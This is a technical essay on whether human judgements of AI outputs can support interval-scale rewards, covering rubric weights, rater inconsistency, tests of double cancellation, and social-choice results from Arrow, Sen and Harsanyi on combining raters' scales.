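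All these methods still need weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists four sources for them: the people who write the rubric, preference data, correlations between items, and adjustments during training. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for making AI agents safer, groups the items into dimensions with fixed weights between 0 and 3. Its developers chose the weights for each type of task by experiment. This is a reasonable way to get good results on the chosen tests, but the weights then reflect what helped training, which may differ from the trade-offs users would make.

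Fitting the weights to preference data comes closest to measuring trade-offs between attributes, because the data are choices between whole responses. This method requires responses whose attributes vary separately, as in a conjoint experiment.

Even agreed weights may not have their intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that judges often give graded scores, with a wider gap between passes and failures on some items than on others. Suppose a judge gives passes 0.95 and failures 0.05 on one item, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another. With equal weights, meeting the first item adds 4.5 times as much reward as meeting the second. This is the problem of units again, and it arises even when the judge always scores a pass above a failure.

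Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, do without assigned points. They use an extension of the Rasch model in which the probability of passing item i is

σ( aᵢ(quality − bᵢ) ).

Here bᵢ is the item's difficulty and aᵢ is how sharply it separates better responses from worse ones. The model estimates each response's quality from which items it passes and which it fails. If the judge checks every item, the maximum-likelihood estimate depends on the passes only through the sum of aᵢ over the passed items, so the aᵢ act as weights.

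In training, the method improved average scores on four sets of rubrics by 1.7 points over a standard method. But it weights items by how informative they are, which can differ from how important they are. If good headings predict quality better than a warning about a dangerous drug interaction does, the headings get the larger weight. The model also assumes that all items reflect one underlying quality, so it isn't designed to represent trade-offs between conflicting qualities.

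*Focal Reward* (2026) describes methods that change the objectives' weights during training, for instance to favour those on which the model can still improve. This may help a language model learn, but the trade-off between two attributes then depends on the stage of training. The ranking of two responses can reverse between stages even if no rater's preferences have changed, so the rewards can't all represent one fixed preference.

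## Do judgements of AI outputs meet the conditions?

A scale with fixed part-worths can describe a rater only if her judgements are stable enough to reveal a preference and that preference is a sum of the attributes' part-worths. A rater can meet either requirement without meeting the other. One who values clarity only in correct outputs may judge the same way every time, but no additive scale fits her. Another may weigh correctness against clarity by an additive rule and still contradict herself because she often misreads the text. Researchers have published far more on whether raters' judgements are stable than on whether they are additive.

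### How often do raters contradict themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They searched two data sets for people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people used a scale from 1 to 100 to score responses from up to four language models to each opening prompt. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, so they judged requests, not AI outputs.

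Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings by one person as inconsistent if the prompts were similar in meaning and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They measured similarity with a small language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. By this definition, 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include some reasonable differences between ratings. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70 pairs with identical prompts, the rater gave different scores to different responses. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. For four of these, Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find one prompt more harmful, for instance because it concerned younger children. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the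 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the expected direction.

They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of her similar pairs. A check in the appendix gives a similar rate, 54.9%, for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. Matching the different models' responses within each PRISM conversation would give roughly that many pairs. If the pool consists mainly of such pairs, the high rates mostly show that raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

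Scores can also vary between occasions without changing the differences between responses, as when a rater scores every response to a prompt 20 points higher on a good day. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so it is more useful to ask people to repeat comparisons than scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed people two responses to one of their own past questions, only one of which drew on stored personal details. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this gap could easily be due to chance.

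An agreement rate of 68% is compatible with stable preferences. Leaving ties aside, a rater who picks the response she values more 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, agrees with herself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model relies on errors like these. But she would also agree with herself 68% of the time if she had a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. The reward gap is about 1.4 for every pair in the first case, whereas in the second it is zero for most pairs and not finite for the others. We can't distinguish these cases from two or three judgements of each pair, but with four, she would split two against two on about 15% of pairs in the first case and 24% in the second.

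The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the 291 clear preferences. This makes the labels more reliable but discards the close comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model uses preference frequencies near 50% to estimate that two responses are close in value.

Other studies found steadier answers to different kinds of question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people changed their answers to controversial moral scenarios about 10% to 18% of the time. They did so more often when the decision was slow or difficult, as one would expect if they valued the options almost equally. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were. Each annotator's ratings stayed stable when they later saw the same pair in reverse order, although different annotators agreed only modestly about overall similarity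 (0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Low agreement between raters is therefore poor evidence that each rater's judgements are unstable.

PRISM also contains evidence of stable preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reports that participants differed stably in how much they rewarded several features of a response, especially length. Participants whose written feedback asked for brevity gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had asked in an earlier conversation. However, the median participant had only six conversations, which is too few to estimate one person's weights well. Using information about an individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11 points.

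### Missing and constructed preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues took a closer look at 44 of the 136 PRISM pairs, in which someone had scored the same model's identical response to an identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart. They classified these by what they thought had caused the difference:

- They called 25 cases (57%) non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no opinion to report. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
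- They called 14 (32%) constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. She could have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- They attributed four (9%) to faults in the measurement, such as a rater who gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.
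- They judged one to be a real but unsettled view.

The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent. The 25 non-attitudes make up less than 4% of the 683 similar pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers.

Their classification is also partly circular. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about its content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like ended up in that group. Individual cases may have other explanations. Someone who scored an accurate explanation of geocaching at 89 and later at 15 may have had no opinion, or may have misread it once. The greeting's score may have depended on other models' replies in the same conversation. A rater could give it 100 next to a useless reply and 50 next to a friendlier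 one without changing her mind about any of the replies.

Constructed preferences can depend systematically on how we ask, which makes them a bigger problem for an interval scale than random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point to experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the other a higher number when rating both. They also cite the finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. If judgements of AI responses behave this way, a scale built from scores or prices could order the responses differently from one built from choices. Collecting more answers of either kind would not show which order to use.

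The PluriHarms data include three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in how harmful they were:

| Subject of the two prompts | Mean harm rating, first wording | Mean harm rating, second wording | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of bank executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Defeating a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

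For the app, many people gave very different ratings to the two wordings, but the differences went both ways and almost cancelled out. For the reactor, the mean rating was 15 points higher for the first wording. One person rated the two wordings 100 and 0. Averaging over raters would remove most of the variation for the app, but not the shift for the reactor.

The reactor example shows a framing effect only if the two prompts are equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, so a rater might have a reason to consider one more dangerous. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and more examples and independent judges would make this evidence stronger.

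### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. For this they used a different measure of inconsistency, which required grouping the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, then divided this by how much the same number of her scores would vary across randomly chosen prompts.

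The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as the shift that filtering produces, but removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points if the halves contributed equally many ratings. In an appendix, they simulate majority votes among five raters. The label changes for 17 prompts when all five raters come from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five come from the less consistent half. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

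The measure may not capture instability, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives 100 to everything about self-harm has a low ratio, while one who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for a method has a higher one. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions and leave a stricter group. The labels change with the choice of raters, but we can't tell from this which labels are right.

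### Could better models or more data solve the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several objections to their argument. One is that developers could use richer models of noise. Suppose a rater answers at random with probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. Then

share choosing A = α/2 + (1 − α) · σ(r_A − r_B).

If α is 0.5 and the true gap between two responses is 2, the better one wins 69% of comparisons, and fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives an estimated gap of 0.80. If the true gap is 4, it wins 74%, and the estimate is 1.05. The true gap has doubled but the estimate is only 1.3 times as large, so random answers distort the spacing of the scale as well as its unit. A developer can correct this after estimating α from pairs with an obvious winner. In this example, the better response would win only 75% of those comparisons.

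Ghafouri and colleagues reply that random answers and answers that depend on wording need different treatment, and that the less consistent raters were also more lenient, so their errors don't cancel. They are right that a model of random noise can't remove a framing effect. Adding a separate term for each wording could remove it, but only if raters see several wordings of the same question. Someone would still have to decide which wording, if any, elicits the preference that the reward should represent.

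Inattention is an incomplete explanation for raters' inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items, although someone can pass an attention check and still skim the next response. The cause matters in practice because better pay or shorter sessions might help an inattentive rater, but they won't give a rater an opinion about a greeting if she has none.

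*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertisements in AI responses, partly supports the objection that errors average out. It repeatedly divided the human judgements into two random halves and estimated overall preferences from each. The split-half reliabilities were 0.975 and 0.966, so the combined result was highly reproducible. But a framing effect that influenced everyone would appear in both halves and raise the agreement between them. The reliabilities also apply only to the group's preferences and don't measure how stable any one person's were.

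Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they haven't shown that filtering or reweighting answers improves a trained reward model. They propose that developers measure the problem by repeating 5% of the items, with at least 20 others in between. For 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each, this would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Repeating items reveals unreliable answers, but developers also have to vary the wording to detect framing effects.

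### Teaching raters to follow a preference model

Researchers can change how raters answer to fit the model, rather than fitting the model to the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, where people compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a map. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. A person could prefer the path that had collected more points so far, or the path whose decisions left the vehicle best placed to earn points later. These two rules sometimes favour different paths, and an algorithm based on the wrong one can learn the wrong rewards.

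Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. Showing people the quantity that a rule depends on, such as the total points, made their choices conform closely to that rule, as did training them to apply it. Changing only the question had weaker effects, which were statistically significant only for some rules and settings. When people had to apply their training in a new setting, they didn't conform to one of the rules at all, perhaps because the task was too tiring. This is a concern for judgements of language model outputs, because raters face a new subject with almost every prompt.

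The researchers argue that they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the underlying rewards. That is plausible in a game where points define success, but AI responses don't come with such points. If we teach a rater to score correctness and clarity separately and add the two scores, her choices will satisfy double cancellation whatever she preferred before, and the trade-off between the two attributes will come from our instructions. In the experiments, the same methods moved people towards conflicting rules, so the fact that people's choices fit a rule after training is no evidence that their preferences already had that form.

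Still, some instructions improve measurement. "Which response is better?" leaves open whether a rater should choose the response she would like to receive or the one that would suit most users. An instruction can clarify this without telling her how to weigh correctness against clarity. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system. A developer may want to know either what people like or what they think a model should learn, so the question has to specify which.

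One could test whether training improved the measurement by checking how well it predicts choices that the training didn't cover. In Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment, for example, labellers chose between two models that differed on three prompts. Suppose half of a group of raters learn a rule for comparing single responses, and all of them also choose between whole models without training. If the trained raters' rewards predict these choices better than the other raters' rewards, the rule has made the measurement more accurate. If they predict the choices worse, the rule has probably replaced part of the raters' original preference.

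### Testing cancellation when answers vary

When a real rater violates double cancellation, it may be an accident, especially if two of the responses are almost equally good. Suppose we ask one rater to make each of the three comparisons from the earlier table that no sum could fit, 20 times each:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Medium correctness, low clarity | Low correctness, medium clarity | 14 |
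| High correctness, medium clarity | Medium correctness, high clarity | 13 |
| Low correctness, high clarity | High correctness, low clarity | 12 |

If all three majorities reflect her preferences, she violates double cancellation. But if she were indifferent in the last comparison, she would still choose the first response 12 or more times out of 20 about a quarter of the time. Her preferences could be additive if even one of the three majorities arose by chance, so we can reject additivity only when each majority is too large to be a likely result of chance. If the majorities were 140, 130 and 120 choices out of 200, even the weakest would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time, and the evidence against additivity would be strong.

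Larger tables have many overlapping conditions, so researchers test them together. In 2001 George Karabatsos introduced a Bayesian method that draws many sets of choice probabilities that satisfy the conditions and are plausible given the data. If the observed frequencies fall outside the range that these sets predict, the conditions are doubtful. In 2009 Clintin Davis-Stober developed a test that doesn't require a prior distribution. It compares the best fit to the data with the conditions imposed to the best fit without them. Because the conditions are inequalities, the usual chi-squared distribution gives the wrong significance level, so the test uses a weighted mixture of chi-squared distributions.

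For a simplified Bayesian calculation, we can start by treating all combinations of the three choice probabilities as equally likely. A quarter of them violate double cancellation, because the three probabilities are either all above 50% or all below it. After we observe 14, 13 and 12 choices out of the 20 repetitions, the probability of a violation rises to about 70%. Neither this calculation nor the count of majorities assumes a logistic curve.

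As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of double cancellation on people's judgements of AI outputs. Models that use a weighted sum are not a substitute for this test, because they assume that the features add up. This includes the model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which predicts 72.8% of clear preferences from 12 features of the responses. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) argues from psychological research that we should expect the features in moral judgements to depend on one another. If so, sums may work less well for judgements of safety than for judgements of style.

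### Axiom tests on language models' own choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran related tests on language models, which can answer the same question thousands of times without getting tired. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, twelve models chose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The tests covered six conditions, including transitivity and Luce's axiom that an extra option should not change the relative odds of choosing the others. Transitivity held almost perfectly, but adding an investment that was clearly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Moving an option to a different place in the list could also change its value.

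The models' order of preference was thus fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences wasn't. An interval scale is supposed to measure strength, and a test of rankings alone would not detect this instability. Buchanan and Foster assumed a particular formula for how return and risk combine, and used it to estimate each model's risk aversion. They did not test double cancellation.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity, the condition shared by a large family of choice models. Seven language models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, which included judging jokes and moral dilemmas. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. In nearly every case, the violations were larger than a single ranking with independent random errors could explain,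 and they persisted even with the order and prompt fixed.

Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. On each occasion, the model behaves as if it picks one of these rankings at random and follows it with some noise. The same could happen with a person who forms her preferences on the spot. Suppose she has three equally common moods, and in each she reverses a different one of the three choices in the table above. A sum can fit her preferences in each mood. But across the moods she makes each of the three choices two thirds of the time, so the choices she makes most often violate double cancellation.

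These results show how to run such tests but are not evidence about people. Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the moral dilemmas, but those answers came from a crowd, so a cycle in them may reflect disagreement between people whose individual preferences are consistent.

### How to run the test on AI responses

A researcher could start with one prompt and two attributes she can vary separately, such as factual errors and clarity. Three levels of each give nine kinds of response. She would write several versions of each kind, at similar lengths, so that raters judge the attributes instead of just remembering their last answer.

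The first step is to test independence. Each attribute has three pairs of levels, and the rater compares each pair at each of the three levels of the other attribute, which makes 18 comparisons. If the rater violates independence, no sum can fit her preferences, so testing can stop there.

If independence holds, only the three comparisons in the table above remain to be checked. They test additivity only if the first two favour the same attribute, because otherwise a sum can fit either result of the third. A pilot study can help to choose suitable levels. For example, if correctness narrowly wins both of the smaller trade-offs, clarity has a realistic chance of winning the large one, which would contradict additivity.

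The number of judgements needed depends on how consistently the rater chooses. Suppose she violates double cancellation and makes each of the three choices 75% of the time. About 35 judgements of each would then give an 80% chance that all three majorities are significant at the 5% level. If she makes each choice only 60% of the time, it takes about 240 of each, or more than 700 in total. The researcher can't avoid tiring one rater by pooling judgements from many, because the example of the three moods applies equally to three people, and each person's preferences could fit a sum while the majority's did not. It is better to test each rater separately and report how many violate the condition.

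Raters should see each pair in both orders and with more than one wording of the question. They may develop new preferences as they become familiar with the task, so the researcher should compare early and late answers. If the violations appear only with one wording or only at the start, they are more likely to come from how the judgements were collected than from how the rater combines the attributes.

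Passing the test on a three-by-three table would be weak evidence, because most rankings that satisfy independence also pass. A table with four levels of each attribute contains 16 three-by-three tables and also allows a test of triple cancellation. Even a good result would apply only to the prompts and levels in the study. For example, a rater may accept minor errors in a recipe in exchange for clarity, but refuse that trade when an error in a dose could harm someone.

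## Can the scales of different raters be put together?

Suppose two raters both pass these tests, so each has her own interval scale. Rater 1 values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. Rater 2 values A at 0 and B at 0.6. If we add the values, A wins by 1 to 0.6. But the unit of rater 2's scale is arbitrary, so we may double all her numbers, and then B wins by 1.2 to 1. Rater 2's choices would be the same either way, so we can't tell from them which sum is right.

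The raters' scales do not need the same zero. If we add 5 to both of rater 2's values, both totals rise by 5 and A still leads by 0.4. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that we can add people's utilities only if they have the same units, but that their zeros need not be comparable.

A developer who wants to protect the rater she serves worst does need comparable zeros. Suppose rater 1 values A at 5 and B at 2, while rater 2 values A at 1 and B at 2. The lowest value is 1 for A and 2 for B, so this developer picks B. If we shift rater 1's zero so that both of that rater's values fall by 4, the lowest value is 1 for A and −2 for B, and she picks A. According to Roberts (2006), even when both differences and levels are comparable, the available rules cannot take account of a range of issues about distribution.

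Earlier, correctness and clarity could be measured in a common unit because the same person traded some of one for some of the other. Nobody makes such trades between rater 1's satisfaction and rater 2's, unless the developer does.

### Sen's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine people's rankings into one overall ranking and meet a few conditions that look mild. The rule must produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever people prefer. It must put A above B if everyone prefers A. Its ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank A against B. There must be no dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always prevail.

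Interval scales contain more information than rankings, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies to them if each person's zero and unit remain arbitrary. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give a short proof in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. If a rater values A above B, we can choose her unit and zero to turn those two values into any other two numbers in the same order. For a single pair of answers, we can therefore learn only which one she prefers from her scale. Since the rule has to rank each pair on its own, it can use only people's rankings.

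Three answers are enough to show the conflict, if we also require the rule to treat the two raters alike:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

The raters disagree about A and B. We can rescale their values so that rater 1 has A at 1 and B at 0, while rater 2 has A at 0 and B at 1. A rule that treats the raters alike must then rank A and B equally. The raters also disagree about B and C, so the same argument shows that the rule must rank B and C equally. By transitivity, it must rank A and C equally too, even though both raters prefer A to C.

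If we no longer require equal treatment but do require that small changes in value never cause a sudden jump in the ranking, the only rule left is to follow one person's scale and ignore everyone else's.

If the raters share a common unit, the conflict disappears, and the only rule that treats them equally is to rank answers by the unweighted sum of their values. Suppose rater 1 puts A 3 above B and rater 2 puts A 3 below B. We can still choose each rater's zero, so we can set A's values to 3 and 0 and B's to 0 and 3. Swapping the raters turns A's values into B's, so the two answers are equally good. Now suppose rater 2 puts A only 1 below B. Imagine an answer C that rater 1 puts 2 above B and rater 2 puts 2 below B. C is as good as B, and both raters put A 1 above C, so A is better than B. The same reasoning shows that the answer with the larger total is always better.

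### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi had offered a different reason for adding in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem with three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
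- If nobody considers lottery A worse than lottery B, then A is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if at least one person prefers it.

It follows that we can write the overall value of an outcome as

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's lottery utility and every weight wᵢ is positive. By the third premise, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility are equally good overall, so overall value can depend only on people's expected utilities. An even chance of two lotteries has an expected utility halfway between theirs, both for each person and overall. A function that preserves halfway points in this way is a weighted sum, apart from a constant.

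The weights come from the overall ranking, which the theorem takes as given. They also depend on the scale we use for each rater, since the overall ranking stays the same if we double rater 2's numbers and halve her weight. If a developer considers A and B equally good in the first example, then w₁ × 1 = w₂ × 0.6, so rater 2's weight is about 1.67 times rater 1's. This is conjoint measurement again, with raters in place of attributes. But the developer has to decide how much one rater's gain matters compared with another's before we can calculate the weights.

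*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how alignment researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that AI systems should follow people's combined preferences. Harsanyi proposed equal weights. He imagined an impartial chooser with the same chance of being each person. This chooser would have to compare being rater 1 and getting A with being rater 2 and getting B, which already requires a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such comparisons need a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

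Critics have also objected to the premises. Suppose A suits rater 1, B suits rater 2, and the two answers are equally good overall. The premises then imply that a language model that always gives A is exactly as good as one that gives A and B half the time each. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that giving both people a chance is fairer in such cases. Anyone who agrees must reject an expected utility axiom for the overall ranking.

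The third premise is also doubtful when people have false beliefs. All raters may prefer an answer that recommends a supplement because they wrongly think the supplement works. Greaves mentions an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. This is a serious problem for judgements of AI outputs, since many of these judgements depend on whether the rater knows the facts.

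Sen and John Weymark also objected that lottery utility may not measure how well off a person is. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, summarises the criticism as being that von Neumann-Morgenstern theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusions need cardinal utility. Any increasing function of a person's lottery utility ranks the outcomes in the same order, and nothing in the theorem makes lottery utility the right measure of well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one definite quantity, so there was no independent scale that lottery utility could fail to match.

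Even if Greaves is right about the word, the choice of scale affects which answer wins. For the rater who disliked risk, the muddled answer was at 0.5 on the conjoint scale and 0.71 on the lottery scale, where 0 is the worst answer and 1 is the best. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding lottery scales, but it supports adding part-worths from trade-offs only if each person's conjoint scale matches their lottery scale.

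### Ways to fix a common unit

The simplest method is to give every rater the same range, by setting her worst answer to 0 and her best to 1. With only these two answers, A and B then tie for the two raters in the first example. If we add an answer C that rater 1 values at 0.5 and rater 2 values at −2.4, rater 2's range grows to 3. Her preference for B over A shrinks to 0.2, so A wins, even though neither rater has changed her mind about A or B. As with the standardised scores earlier, the unit depends on which answers we include, and a different C could have made B win.

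This method avoids Sen's theorem by dropping the condition that the ranking of A and B depends only on opinions of A and B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, surprisingly few writers have tried to justify that condition, so dropping it may be acceptable. But giving every rater the same range also involves the value judgement that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. A rater who finds all the answers nearly interchangeable gets as much influence as one who considers the worst answer dangerous.

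Scaling raters to equal standard deviations distributes influence differently from scaling them to equal ranges. Suppose rater 1 thinks 99 of 100 answers are equally good and one is awful, while rater 2 likes half of them and dislikes the other half. If both raters' scores are scaled to a range of 1, the gap between a good answer and a bad one is 1 for both. If they are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 instead, the gap is about 10 for rater 1 and 2 for rater 2, so rater 1's single objection gets about five times as much weight as each of rater 2's.

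Dividing each labeller's stated payments by their standard deviation changes how much influence each labeller has, because the divisor differs from one labeller to another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the division loses nothing, because multiplying or dividing rewards by a constant leaves the preference unchanged, but that is true only for one labeller and one constant.

They acknowledge that the adjustment could be wrong, but are reassured that the distribution of the adjusted values has a single peak and thin tails. This shape is no evidence that the units are comparable. Even if every improvement mattered ten times as much to one labeller as to another, dividing by the standard deviations would give both the same spread, and the combined distribution would look the same.

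Wolfert goes further and argues that a weighted sum of standardised scores is the only valid rule for combining criteria, partly because standardising preserves the ratios of differences on each criterion. But dividing by the range, or by any other positive number, preserves them too. D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci prove that fairly weak assumptions can considerably narrow the form of a standardisation. They treat the choice as partly normative, so someone still has to defend the assumptions.

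Money could provide a common unit, but adding dollars gives wealthy people more influence because it counts a dollar equally whoever pays it. Suppose rater 1 would pay $1 to get A instead of B, and rater 2 would pay $0.60 to get B instead of A. Adding dollars favours A. But if rater 2 is poorer and a dollar matters twice as much to her, getting B is worth as much to her as $1.20 is to rater 1, which is more than rater 1 would gain from A.

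Whitfill and Slocum describe payments from a fixed budget that covers all prompts. If everyone imagines the same budget, differences in wealth should matter less, but each rater then has the same total to spend whether the improvements are vital or trivial to her. Dividing the payments by each rater's standard deviation also removes the dollar as a common unit.

Shared anchors are two reference responses that have the same two values on every rater's scale. For example, we could set a refusal to answer at 0 and a complete, correct answer at 1. Adding other answers then doesn't change the unit, as it can when we scale by the range or standard deviation. Using shared anchors requires the value judgement that the difference between them matters equally to everyone, which is doubtful if one rater is an expert who could have written the complete answer herself and another is a beginner who depends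 on it.

We could also use the smallest improvement each person can notice as a common unit. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparisons between people and draws on Francis Edgeworth's concept of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If every noticeable step counts equally, a trained editor who perceives twenty steps between two answers has twice the influence of a reader who perceives ten. Estimating a separate Bradley-Terry scale for each rater and adding the results has a similar effect, because a rater who chooses more consistently gets larger gaps between answers.

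Evidence can help us choose between these units. Harsanyi argued that comparisons between people are fallible but not meaningless. If we knew how people's upbringing, education and other characteristics determine what they enjoy, we could estimate how much each person gains. He accepted that these estimates are less reliable for people whose background is very different from our own. For AI outputs, we can sometimes look at consequences. A wrong dose in an answer is more dangerous for a patient who will follow it than for a pharmacist who will notice the error.

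Such evidence may justify weighting raters unequally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether an output meets a standard, such as harmlessness, which is very different from reporting their own welfare. Giving raters equal weight therefore needn't give equal weight to the people the outputs affect. Among other things, they suggest selecting raters from the people a potential harm would affect most, who are also likely to know more about it.

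### Are the raters judging the same thing?

A common unit is little use if raters are measuring different things. Suppose someone tells an AI system that she has failed an exam. Response X explains how to retake it, and response Y consoles her. Two raters agree that X scores 4 for information and 1 for warmth, and that Y scores 1 for information and 4 for warmth. For helpfulness, rater 1 gives X a 4 and Y a 1, while rater 2 does the reverse.

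Raters may understand the word "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that it can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Psychometricians call this a failure of measurement invariance, which requires that a question measure the same thing in every group. The average helpfulness score here is 2.5 for both responses. If the developer meant "informative", the equal averages hide a 3-point difference between the responses that the raters agree on.

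Repeating the question doesn't reveal the problem, because both raters may answer the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other checks, including interviews about how raters interpret the criteria and an analysis of differential item functioning, which looks for groups who answer a question differently even though they are alike on the quality the question is meant to measure. For example, we could check whether helpfulness scores differ between groups of raters who gave a response the same scores for information and warmth.

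But such a difference could also come from the raters' weights. Both raters may understand "helpful" as "good overall" but care about different attributes, which would produce the same scores as before. To tell the two explanations apart, we can define "helpful" as "informative" and ask again. If the raters now agree, but still disagree about which response they would rather receive, they have different weights. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalised models may be needed when raters have different values, but that the question should be improved when raters read it differently.

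Raters can also agree on what a criterion means and still give different scores. Two people may both take "correct" to mean factually accurate, but one scores an answer 4 and the other scores it 2. The second rater may have found an error that the first one missed, in which case someone should check the fact instead of averaging the scores to 3 or using a personalised reward. Or both may have found the same error, and the second rater is stricter about it.

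### When averaging part-worths is legitimate

Suppose now that two raters agree about the attributes of every answer and differ only in their weights. Their part-worths, which come from each rater's own trade-offs, are:

| Improvement | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an error | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Making a muddled answer clear | 1 | 3 | 2 |

On average, clarity is worth more than removing the error, so a clear answer with an error scores higher than a muddled answer without one. But if we triple rater 1's numbers, the averages become 3.5 for removing the error and 3 for clarity, and the muddled answer scores higher.

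Averaging the raters' trade-offs still involves choosing a unit, even though a ratio of part-worths has none. Removing an error is worth 2 improvements in clarity to rater 1 and a third of one to rater 2. The average is 1.17, so removing an error seems to matter more. But if we measure clarity in errors instead, an improvement in clarity is worth 0.5 errors to rater 1 and 3 to rater 2. The average is 1.75, so clarity seems to matter more. In the first calculation we implicitly assume that an improvement in clarity matters equally to both raters, and in the second that removing an error does.

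Geometric means don't depend on the raters' units, but they can reverse a preference that all the raters share. Suppose that better correctness, clarity and tone are worth 4, 1 and 4.5 to rater 1, and 1, 4 and 4.5 to rater 2. One answer has better correctness and clarity, and the other has better tone. Both raters prefer the first answer, by 5 to 4.5. The geometric means of their part-worths are 2, 2 and 4.5, so the second answer scores higher, by 4.5 to 4.

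Averaging raters' part-worths is legitimate if three conditions hold. Each rater's preferences must be additive over the same attributes, with the same meaning for each level. The raters' scales must have a defensible common unit. And the developer must want to maximise the sum of the raters' values rather than, for example, protect the rater she serves worst. The average is then also an additive scale, because averaging the raters' total values for an output gives the same result as adding up their average part-worths.

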